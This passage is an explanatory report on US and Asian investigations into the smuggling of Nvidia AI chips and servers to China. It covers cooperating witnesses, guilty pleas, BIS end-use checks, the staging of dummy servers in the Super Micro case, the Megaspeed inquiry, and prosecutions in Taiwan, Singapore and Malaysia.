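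The same day, a senior employee of Yuan's parent company in Beijing suggested that if Homeland Security contacted one of the inspectors, he should say his company had sent him to do an inventory. That answer was true but left out a great deal. Yuan asked what Fortune Global's relationship to the goods was and said they needed to decide quickly what to say, "based on the facts".

That reply could help Yuan's defense, because it suggests that he wanted a truthful answer and perhaps didn't know whose goods his staff had counted. But representatives of Fortune Global had been in the group chat with him for a week. On 21 May another senior colleague had described Fortune Global in the chat as a "best friend" of the Beijing firm and promised an all-out effort to help it. Two days later Yuan agreed to keep the inspectors from mentioning China.

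In June the discussion moved from what to say to which documents to produce. On 5 June a senior colleague circulated a paper called "Equipment Procurement Framework" that gave several possible histories of the purchase. In one, a Singapore company had bought the equipment and sold it to the second Colorado company, which had leased it to Yuan's company in Virginia. The next day the colleague added Yuan to a chat about the detention, where a member suggested what to list on the forms as each product's user and purpose. All the products were supposedly for use in the United States.

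The same colleague posted another document on 6 June. It said that contracts, purchase orders and invoices were missing, and that members would have to fill them in after deciding on "the path of transaction". It also included the question of whether the path they had designed might itself violate US export rules. This is hard to explain innocently, because a company that had really bought the equipment would know who had sold it and would not need to choose a seller.

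The messages Fox quotes support a smaller role for Yuan than Fox's claim that he "directed" the discussions about this story. Other people wrote the documents and proposed the false answers, while Yuan attended a meeting, received the files and warned in a voice message that the changes would look obvious. He may have been trying to stop the plan or to improve it. The June messages aren't direct evidence of what he knew on 21 May, when he allegedly joined the conspiracy, although a jury may think that a man with nothing to hide would have objected more clearly.

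### The employee in Sterling

Fox refers to the employee who reported the 85 A100s in Yuan's office as Cooperating Witness-1, or CW-1. Agents approached him and he agreed to provide information. Fox states that CW-1 has no criminal history and is not helping in return for money or leniency. He is in the United States lawfully and is applying for permanent residence. Fox had good reason to disclose the application, because a defence lawyer could argue that it makes CW-1 want to please the government even if nobody has promised him anything.

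Unlike a seized phone, CW-1 could tell agents about instructions while there was still time to act on them. On 29 May, a contact in China asked him to remove the Nvidia labels from 85 packages and put new marks on the outer boxes. CW-1 told agents the same day, while the GPUs were still in the office. He gave them photographs, the removed labels and the bill of lading, which let them follow the shipment to New Jersey.

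On 2 June he also opened a parcel from Hong Kong that had reached the office three days earlier. It contained hundreds of preprinted "SANDKYAN" labels, which no agent seems to have expected to find. They were identical to the labels on the GPUs in the New Jersey warehouse. Shipping papers and company addresses also connected the two sets of GPUs, but the parcel is better evidence that the same people were behind both.

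CW-1's account of Yuan's instructions is less well supported. According to Fox, Yuan directed that CW-1 not attach the fake labels. The written evidence is an exchange in which CW-1 asked a senior employee of the parent company whether he should answer the contact in the group chat. The employee replied that Yuan did "not want that done" because there could be problems. CW-1 later told agents he took this to mean that Yuan accepted the removal of Nvidia's labels but thought fake ones would look suspicious.

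"That" could equally refer to answering in the chat. The colleague was also reporting Yuan's wishes secondhand. CW-1 may well have understood the message correctly, since he knew the people and the rest of the conversation, but a jury would need to hear him explain it and decide whether to trust him.

CW-1 was also involved in the New Jersey inspection before his first dated report to agents, on 28 May. On 23 May a senior colleague wrote that CW-1 would soon be arranging for his "associates", apparently the staff who would inspect the goods. If he was cooperating by then, BIS had both a source among the people organising the inspection and an undercover agent negotiating with them.

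### The worker arrested on an immigration charge

Agents arrested Engineer-1 in New York on 29 May 2025, one day after the open detention ended the undercover operation. An earlier arrest might have alarmed the people negotiating for the goods. He was charged with improper entry for allegedly crossing the border from Mexico near McAllen, Texas. That charge let agents arrest him without first proving that he knew anything about export controls.

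He made a statement after agents read him his rights, and they interviewed him again on 25 July with his lawyer present. He said he had relabelled goods for Gong four or five times at warehouses in New Jersey. Gong paid him in cash or by cheque and lent him his vehicle to get there. The labels were always at the warehouse when he arrived. He said he had learned the work from a Chinese citizen who had since gone home. When agents showed him photographs of other "engineers", he confirmed they had worked with him.

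Investigators can check much of Engineer-1's account. A cheque leaves a bank record, and the chat confirms that Gong sent him to Secaucus. Engineer-1 also told the undercover agent about the labels before being arrested, when he had no reason to help the government.

Engineer-1 is less helpful on Gong's state of mind. He said Gong never told him why the boxes needed new labels, but that he suspected it "was not a good thing". He had seen videos on Chinese platforms explaining that products like these could not be exported to China. This is evidence only of Engineer-1's own suspicions. Prosecutors can argue that if a hired worker could learn this from videos, the owner of a technology company probably knew it too, but the jury would have to infer that.

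Engineer-1 also had a stronger motive than CW-1 to say what investigators wanted to hear. He faced a criminal charge and had done the relabelling himself, so he had good reason to blame Gong. O'Neill doesn't say whether prosecutors offered him anything. Engineer-1 is not among the seventeen defendants in the smuggling cases.

### What Hsu and Sun agreed to

A guilty plea ends the dispute over what that defendant knew. It helps prosecutors pursue other people mainly if the defendant also agrees to cooperate. Cooperation usually means giving truthful information and testifying, and in return prosecutors may ask the judge for a shorter sentence.

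Alan Hao Hsu's company began buying GPUs in October 2024, after being dormant since 2014. The company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for about $160.8 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*. The Department of Justice later announced that Hsu and the company had pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Agents swore out the complaints against Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 2 December.

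The complaints offer little evidence that Hsu informed on the other two, though this order of events might suggest it. Neither complaint cites a statement by Hsu, and both use shipping records and payments to describe his purchases. The main witnesses were CW-1, Engineer-1 and the logistics company's representative, and agents had spoken to all three by July 2025. Hsu may still have provided information that the agents left out, but they had a strong case without it.

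No cooperation terms for Hsu are public. When the Department of Justice announced the case in December 2025, he was free on bond while Yuan and Gong were in custody. That difference isn't a reliable sign of a deal, because judges decide on bail largely based on whether a defendant is likely to flee or is a danger to others.

There is more evidence of cooperation by Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. EconoTimes reports that he must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, under an agreement it dates to 12 November 2026, five weeks after he pleaded guilty. Defendants normally sign a plea agreement before pleading guilty, so the November date may be when the court released the document, or it may belong to a separate agreement. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* cites newly unsealed documents for its account of the plea, so at least part of the file had been sealed.

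Sun's sentencing date is consistent with cooperation. It is set for September 2027, after both trial dates that news outlets have reported for co-defendant Wally Liaw. Courts often postpone sentencing a cooperating defendant until after the testimony, when the judge can see how much the defendant helped. Until sentencing, Sun remains under home detention in New York, and two accounts at Taishin Bank are frozen.

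The declared buyer in the Super Micro case was a real company that ordered and apparently paid for the servers, so the trial of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, may depend on whether he knew where they were going. Sun's testimony could matter a great deal because he may be able to describe conversations that left no written record. Liaw's lawyers would probably answer that Sun has a motive to lie, since he wants a shorter sentence, and a record of deception, since he has admitted to obstruction in a case that involves dummy servers.

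Neither plea is known to have led to new charges. At the December 2025 press conference, the US attorney in Houston called Hsu's conviction "just the beginning of Operation Gatekeeper", but a year later no further defendants in that investigation had become public. It is too early to conclude much about Sun's plea. Greg Lui was arrested a week before it, and prosecutors may want Sun mainly as a witness against people they have already charged.

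### A ruling that excluded evidence

According to EconoTimes, a court has excluded key evidence in one of five prosecutions. The five appear to be all the investigations except the one into Zheng, Kelly and English. EconoTimes doesn't report which case it was, what the evidence was, how investigators obtained it, why the judge excluded it or what evidence prosecutors have left.

The Houston dispute over White House records concerned what the defence could see. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had indicated that he would dismiss the case if prosecutors withheld the records, according to Bloomberg Tax. He later dropped the demand for them, but that decision did not exclude any of the prosecution's evidence.

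## End-use checks abroad

Once a server has left the United States, American agents cannot inspect it on their own authority, but they can conduct an end-use check, in which they ask the buyer to show it to them. In 2025, BIS conducted these checks on two companies it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips on a very large scale. Prosecutors allege that two men prepared a warehouse full of fake servers before one of the visits.

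### How a check works

BIS makes two kinds of check. Before it decides on a licence application, it may send someone to find out whether the buyer exists and has a believable use for the goods. After delivery, it may send someone to find the goods, a check it calls a post-shipment verification. In most of the alleged AI chip schemes, BIS had no application to prompt the first kind of check, because the declared sales did not need a licence.

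Analysts at BIS headquarters choose most of the sites, using licence applications, export filings, tips and intelligence. Export control officers, who are BIS agents posted to American embassies and consulates, usually make the visits. BIS also sends agents from the United States on short trips, and sometimes asks other embassy staff to do the checks.

None of these people has police powers abroad. The buyer can turn them away, and the host government can forbid the visit. In China, the Ministry of Commerce must approve each check, and its officials attend. In many other countries, the officer arranges the visit with the company, sometimes after telling the local authorities. A buyer who has made an appointment knows about the check in advance, though the amount of notice varies.

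At the site, the officer checks the model, quantity and ideally the serial numbers of the goods against the paperwork. The officer also asks how the buyer uses the goods and considers whether the premises fit the answer. Checking a single machine tool is easy, but an officer with one day to check several thousand boxed servers will probably have to count boxes and open a sample.

If the officer can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions to supply it, and for goods that need no licence they must first get a signed statement in which the company agrees, among other things, to cooperate with checks. If there is evidence of diversion, BIS can add the company to the Entity List, which means exporters need licences that BIS often refuses. The evidence can also lead to a criminal investigation. Since October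 2022, BIS's policy has been to start adding a company to the Unverified List if a government blocks checks for 60 days, and to start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days.

BIS has had about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years, and it makes between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks in a normal year. That is roughly two a week for each officer, though visiting agents do some of the checks. The checks cover every kind of controlled export, and BIS publishes no separate figure for sites with AI chips. As of 2025, a single officer covered Australia and Southeast Asia, a region that features in all six of the charged investigations.

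An end-use check can be useful even if nobody finds a chip. The officer in Singapore, for example, learned that ALX's named customer was not at its address, which is hard to explain away. A check that finds everything apparently in order is much more difficult to interpret.

### A customer that grew too fast

The Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors call Company-1, was a real company with an office and employees. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), apparently an updated version of the article by Hawkins and Lindberg, identifies it as OBON Corp. of Bangkok, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. American authorities have not publicly accused OBON of anything. The same sources named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several final customers, which Alibaba denies.

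OBON had a plausible reason to buy AI servers. In May 2024 it announced it would put Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok and launch Siam AI, which became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI says it had no part in any smuggling and that it imports GPUs for its own use. When a Bloomberg reporter went to OBON's official address, a member of the building's staff confirmed that OBON employees worked there but would not let the reporter in.

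Super Micro's compliance team had grown suspicious of Company-1 by October 2024. According to the indictment, sales to the company had risen quickly and brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024. The team paused shipments and began an audit. Commercial import records that Bloomberg consulted show that OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply at the same time, which is good evidence that OBON is Company-1.

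The pause didn't last. Prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw and Steven Chang worked to get the team's holds removed. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, they accuse Chang of agreeing with the buyer's executives on how to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

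A small data centre in Bangkok could not power 2,000 servers with eight H100s each. One such server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 would need some 20 megawatts before cooling. The buyer therefore had to show the auditors other data centres or explain why the servers were being kept in storage.

OBON's imports recovered in 2025 and climbed steeply in April and May. A US rule was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, though the Trump administration scrapped it before it took effect. Liaw wrote, "Let us run fast before May 13!" in a message that Fortune (2026) quotes from the indictment. A legitimate Thai buyer would also have hurried to beat the deadline, so the message alone proves little. But prosecutors date the diversion of at least $510 million of servers to the same few weeks. Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments again in April and soon lifted the hold.

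Government analysts would have had trouble seeing this in American export filings. According to the Department of Justice, servers assembled in the United States often went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan before going to the buyer. An export filing for the first leg would have shown a well-known manufacturer shipping its products to its own facilities. The second leg began in Taiwan and needed no American export filing. BIS would have needed Thai import records or Super Micro's sales records to see how much the buyer was receiving.

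### The August audit

Super Micro's compliance team ordered another review of the buyer in the summer of 2025, and its auditors visited in August. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China by then, and that the defendants had staged thousands of "dummies", non-working physical copies of the servers, where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases.

According to the indictment, the buyer paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the visit. That auditor may have seen less of the warehouses as a result. It is not clear whether this was the "friendly" auditor, or how closely the others inspected the servers.

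The number of diverted servers is also uncertain. The Department of Justice announcement quotes the FBI's James Barnacle as saying "hundreds of servers". *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the same quotation with "significant quantities of servers". The vaguer wording fits the other allegations better, because replacing hundreds of missing servers would not require thousands of dummies.

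The company's compliance team noticed the growth in sales, stopped shipments twice and ordered at least two reviews. It probably did not detect the diversion itself. Rybicki, an outside lawyer or consultant quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. The team had no auditor it could rely on, and it lacked the authority to keep a hold in place when a co-founder of the company wanted the servers to move.

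*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, treats the case as a lesson about leaving enforcement to companies. That lesson is fair but incomplete, because the government's own inspectors went to see the same dummies four months later.

Super Micro's account of who was involved has changed somewhat. In May 2026, while its independent directors were investigating with outside lawyers and consultants, chief executive Charles Liang told investors that nobody at the company was involved beyond those named in the indictment. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that the company later dismissed several people but maintained that senior management had not known. The employees may have been dismissed for carelessness rather than for taking part,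 but the dismissals make Liang's assurance look premature.

### The hold and the December inspection

Several days after the August visit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the buyer. The request was still in force when the grand jury returned the indictment in March 2026. The request is the earliest public sign that the government suspected the buyer, and prosecutors have not explained it.

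The timing suggests somebody told BIS about the audit. An employee who had seen the dummies or knew about the entertainment would have had good reason to do so. But other explanations fit almost as well. Agents may already have been investigating and waited for the audit to finish. Import records could have led them to the buyer without the company's help. Prosecutors also announced the ALX arrests in August, and agents may have learned about other suppliers from the two dealers' phones they had just seized. Super Micro says it has cooperated with the investigation, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* (2026), but cooperation could have begun after BIS made its request.

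That August, a broker sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department press release about arrests for AI chip smuggling. Fortune reports that he replied with a row of sobbing emojis and, according to prosecutors, kept working with Chang and Sun. A jury may read the emojis as fear, although they don't show what he was afraid of.

BIS carried out its post-shipment verification in December 2025. The buyer knew about the visit in advance and now had a strong reason to pass, because a good result might have persuaded BIS to lift the hold. At a warehouse the buyer rented, Sun and another broker took some of the August dummies out of their boxes. Using a hair dryer, presumably to soften the glue, they removed labels and serial-number stickers and attached them to the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and Sun has since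 pleaded guilty.

Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. eWeek writes that the two men took them from genuine server boxes as well as from dummies, while Patel writes that they came from real shipping documents. The Department of Justice doesn't specify. The difference matters for judging the inspection because, if the stickers carried real servers' serial numbers, an officer could have checked every number in the warehouse against Super Micro's sales records and found that they all matched.

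Prosecutors have also not disclosed what the inspectors concluded. They describe the staging as an "attempt" to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it worked. BIS kept its hold afterwards, so the visit evidently didn't clear the buyer. The inspectors may have recognised the dummies, or agents may already have had enough other evidence to keep the hold whatever the inspectors reported.

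### What exposed the dummies

The December visit can't have been the first signal, because BIS had asked for the hold four months earlier. A suspicion inside Super Micro led to the company's first audit, in October 2024, but nothing public links that audit to a report to the government. The August audit could have been a trigger. If so, someone probably noticed or disclosed something about it, since the staged servers were there to produce a clean result.

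Other evidence seems to have exposed both stagings later. The camera footage shows the preparations for the December staging. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages, some of which discuss how to hide the scheme from the compliance team and American authorities, so the messages may cover August as well. The prosecutors' photographs of the August dummies may have come from the audit's own records. If so, the photographs had originally reassured Super Micro, and investigators could have compared them with the December footage, seen the same machines, and used the photographs as evidence against the company's co-founder.

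The warehouse's owner may have given investigators footage from ordinary security cameras, or the Thai police may have collected it, if the warehouse was in Thailand. A member of the group may have had a copy on a phone. The authorities may also have installed the cameras themselves because they expected the buyer to prepare for the visit. In that case, the inspection would have worked rather like the two-week wait in New Jersey.

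The one small clue is that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York thanked the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles requests to foreign governments for evidence and for the return of fugitives. That office may have requested the footage, but the grand jury returned its indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection, and formal requests for evidence often take longer. The office may instead have been helping with Chang, who was abroad. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, which is hard to reconcile with his status as a fugitive, since defendants normally have to appear in court to enter a plea.

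A later subpoena may bring out more about the audits, though it can't explain the footage. Patel reports that Liaw's trial was postponed after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be material to his defence. A grand jury would have an obvious reason to want the company's audit files. Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, might want them too, for example if they show that other managers approved the shipments.

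### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. It is not known to have been charged. The Department of Commerce and the Department of Justice don't usually comment on open investigations, but they published a short chronology of the Megaspeed investigation on 16 November 2026.

According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" for diversion of sensitive semiconductors turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal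 investigation.

This is the clearest official statement that an AI chip investigation began with monitoring rather than a tip or a detained shipment. It is also very vague, since "monitoring" could mean searching export filings, reviewing companies' websites, using intelligence reports or all of these. The departments wrote the statement to defend their handling of the case, so they had a reason to stress their own initiative.

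It made sense to get Nvidia's sales records before the visit. Agents could arrive knowing roughly how many chips Megaspeed should have, and they could compare its answers with documents it hadn't supplied. The local officers could also help with access, which American agents can't demand on their own. But if Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed before the visit, Megaspeed had reason to expect questions. The statement gives only the month, June, for both events.

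It doesn't give the result of the check. The visit was called an "enforcement action" and a criminal investigation followed, which might suggest that the agents found something wrong. But the investigation may equally have opened because of the sales records, or because Commerce had done all it could. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports Megaspeed's reply that its business is legitimate and lawful, and that Huang left on 30 August 2025.

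Singapore police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and the government has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

### The dispute over the Megaspeed inquiry

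The inquiry became political in November 2026, after news reports that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang and that some American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Reports about what happened inside the Commerce Department after the June check matter more to the export investigation.

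Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects the competing accounts. The New York Times, citing an unnamed Commerce official, reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials in August 2025. The email allegedly said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The officials declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

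Unnamed sources also told the newspaper that Commerce paused its work later in 2025 at the Justice Department's request, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesperson replied that the department had acted "strictly by the book" and was enforcing its rules aggressively. The Justice Department declined to comment on a continuing investigation, but a week later it published the chronology with Commerce.

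These accounts contradict each other less than the argument about them suggests. Both sides agree that Commerce began the inquiry and the Justice Department took it over. Commerce investigators often stand back when prosecutors open a criminal case, so that two sets of officials don't question the same witnesses. The joint statement includes a promise to correct inaccurate reporting but doesn't identify the reports, and it doesn't mention the emails, the alleged permission or a pause. Kessler's reported instruction can support either side, because a careful official might have written it to staff in any case, or an official might have written it after learning that the staff had put the matter on record.

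Senior officials added to the confusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had reportedly pushed to blacklist Megaspeed, said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen", apparently meaning that the decision belonged to Commerce. Three days later President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." The remark leaves unclear whether "it" was the investigation or the blacklisting, and whether Trump was admitting a delay or only saying that one was possible.

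Singapore has separately complained that it asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and received only "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, citing The Washington Post. The June check had depended on Singaporean officers. If the complaint is accurate, other governments could be slower to agree to such checks. The two countries have since said they will continue to discuss the case.

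No public evidence shows that contact between Nvidia and Commerce changed the course of the investigation. There is also no other public explanation for why a check in June 2025 had led to neither charges nor a blacklisting by December 2026. Complex cases can easily take that long. Tommy Shad English was charged two years after the tip about him, even though all his orders had failed.

### How checks could reveal more

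A successful check establishes only that certain goods were in a certain place on one day, not that they were there the week before or will be there the week after. In the Super Micro case, a check might not have established even that, because the warehouse held lookalikes.

Inspectors could rule out dummies by reading serial numbers from running machines. Nvidia GPUs store identifying numbers electronically, and standard software can display them. An officer could pick servers at random, have them switched on, and compare their numbers with the manufacturer's records. A copy with no working parts would fail this check. The process takes longer than counting boxes and needs power at the site, but a buyer who has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for each server should be able to turn some of them on. Inspectors would also have reason to question a buyer who has left thousands of servers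 in storage for months, because AI hardware loses value quickly.

Shorter notice of inspections would also help. The alleged preparations in December took time, two people and a stock of dummies, and they depended on knowing that inspectors were coming. BIS can't arrive unannounced in countries that insist on approving each visit, but it could ask exporters to make cooperation at short notice a condition of sale. It could also write such conditions into the licences newly required for Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries.

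Between visits, software could report where the chips are. The method researchers most often propose relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a key that only it holds. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. For example, if a computer in Bangkok receives the answer 5 milliseconds after sending the message, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. The nearest part of China is more than 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so the chip can't be in China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

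The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to explore features of this kind. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator from Arkansas, proposed in a letter to Lutnick that October trying them with willing companies on chips shipped to Malaysia. He suggested faster customs clearance for shipments that had them, which would give honest buyers a reason to accept the inconvenience. He also wanted the United States to help Malaysia find out who really owns its new data-centre companies. Analysts who choose sites for checks could then start with the buyers whose owners are hardest to identify.

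Location verification would work better as a supplement to visits than as a replacement. It works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so someone would still have to inspect servers that are supposedly in storage. BIS could at least use the lack of a signal to decide which warehouses to visit first. Location verification also can't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies can generally rent computing power from data centres abroad without breaking American law, as Bloomberg notes, so a chip could never leave Bangkok and still be used entirely by a customer in China.

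Manufacturers can make some of these improvements without waiting for a rule. In *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Nvidia was tightening its checks on AI servers in response to the investigations. Nvidia and the server makers have the serial numbers an inspector would need, and they can refuse to supply a customer who won't switch the machines on.

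## Cases opened by authorities outside the United States

Authorities in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia have each opened their own cases over AI servers. Local police and customs officers can search a warehouse, take the company's records and arrest the people who run it, whereas American officers need permission to search a warehouse in Southeast Asia. But local authorities can bring charges only under their own laws, which punish slightly different conduct from the American ones.

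### Taiwan's 130 servers

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 GPU, which is newer than the H200 and B200. One defendant was an Nvidia manager, and two had worked for Super Micro's Taiwan unit. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

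The prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (AP, 2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan that helped them move those eight. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, whose papers listed Japan as the destination, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026).

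False customs declarations may explain how 16 of these servers could be sent directly to China. According to Taiwan News, the first three suspects allegedly gave false information on the declarations to make the technology look less important. If they did so for the direct shipments, the destination alone might not have attracted attention.

In May 2026, in the first public step of the case, prosecutors and Coast Guard officers raided the three men's properties in Keelung and took evidence from 12 locations. They questioned the men overnight. The next day a court agreed to hold them incommunicado because they might flee, tamper with evidence or collude with witnesses, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Investigators detained the Nvidia manager in July.

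The prosecutors have not publicly explained what first alerted them, though the customs stop is the best candidate. By the time news of the May arrests spread, the authorities had seized about 50 servers with false papers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, and they knew that an earlier batch had got through. Those 50 are probably the 56 servers in the indictment. But customs officers may have stopped the servers because of a tip, or because prosecutors were already watching the exporters.

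Super Micro told AP that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities. The company may have reported them, or it may have handed over records after the investigation began. The order of the arrests fits the second possibility slightly better, because investigators first arrested the people who were moving the servers and reached the Nvidia manager about two months later.

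### The inspection in Taiwan

The manager's surname is Chang, spelled Zhang in some reports. He is not Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager charged in New York. Prosecutors call him the key figure because he was responsible for authorising the release of the GPUs.

According to Focus Taiwan, buyers of these servers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and provide documents about their use. For orders above about eight servers, staff also had to inspect the installation site. The supposed user was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company. According to The Next Web (2026), prosecutors say that Chang and one of the Super Micro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data centre and hid that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space for the order. Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale of all 130 servers.

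He also allegedly concealed that the buyer didn't have enough money and that the funds came from a Chinese company, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia employee charged in Taiwan over alleged illegal AI chip exports* (2026). If that is right, he knew the two facts most likely to have stopped the sale, and his job was to look for them. Unlike in the Super Micro case, where dummies were meant to fool inspectors, prosecutors here allege that one of the inspectors took part in the scheme.

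The profits could have been large. The Next Web reports that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, close to double the American price. At that price, the 74 servers that arrived would have been worth about $74 million, although prosecutors have not put a value on the shipments.

Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and document forgery. The ninth faces a related charge of siphoning money from a distributor. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four of the nine, including Chang. The person in charge of Flying Tiger is still wanted, and no verdict is known.

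### Singapore's fraud charges

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off, according to K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister. He told reporters that it had not come from the United States or any other government, but didn't describe the sender or the contents (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

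Prosecutors allege that Wei, Woon and Li lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Wei and Woon are accused of telling Dell that Aperia International would be the end-user. In March 2025 prosecutors added a charge that the two had falsely assured Super Micro that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient or end users, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025). Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. Prosecutors estimate that the case involves US$390 million of transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

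Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, became the fourth defendant in April 2026. In July, the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) announced charges against four companies and further fraud charges, which named Asus as a third supplier. Wei also faces a money laundering charge over a house worth about S$55 million. Police say he paid for it partly with about S$38 million in criminal proceeds, and they have barred its sale.

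On 13 November 2026 a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges, one for each transaction in which two companies he helped to run allegedly acquired servers from Aperia International. The transactions covered 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). That article describes the charges as consenting to fraud in one place and as money laundering in another. Money laundering must be correct, because CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) also describes them that way and the ten-year maximum sentence is the one for laundering. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, and no later plea or verdict is known.

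### Malaysia's airport seizures

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, which the shipment's papers described as electric components. The servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an AP report carried by Fortune. Officials have declined to name either country.

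The shipment lacked the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025 for exports of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Malaysia introduced the rule under American pressure and applied it to goods in transit as well as to exports by Malaysian companies, so it covers cargo that changes planes in an airport free zone without formally entering the country.

Officers had made a similar discovery in June, when they seized 72 servers in the same zone. Those servers were listed in their papers as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs valued the June servers at 52.9 million ringgit and the October ones at 49.5 million, so each October server was worth more than twice as much. The October servers probably contained newer chips or more of them.

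Customs believes that one syndicate was behind both shipments and that it has made five smuggling attempts in all. What officers learned in June may therefore have led to the October inspection. They haven't explained why they opened the June shipment. It could have been a routine check, or a response to a tip or a request from another government.

No charges are known to have followed the seizure. In October customs said only that it had called in a Malaysian firm that had handled the shipment. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that officials have not identified the chips' manufacturer or the final recipient. They presumably think the chips are American, since the permit rule would not otherwise apply. China is an obvious guess for the destination, but this is unconfirmed.

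### How the charge shapes the search

American prosecutors must prove that a defendant knowingly exported chips to China, or tried to, without a licence. The three Asian cases don't depend on proving that, which is a large part of why those investigations look so different from the American ones.

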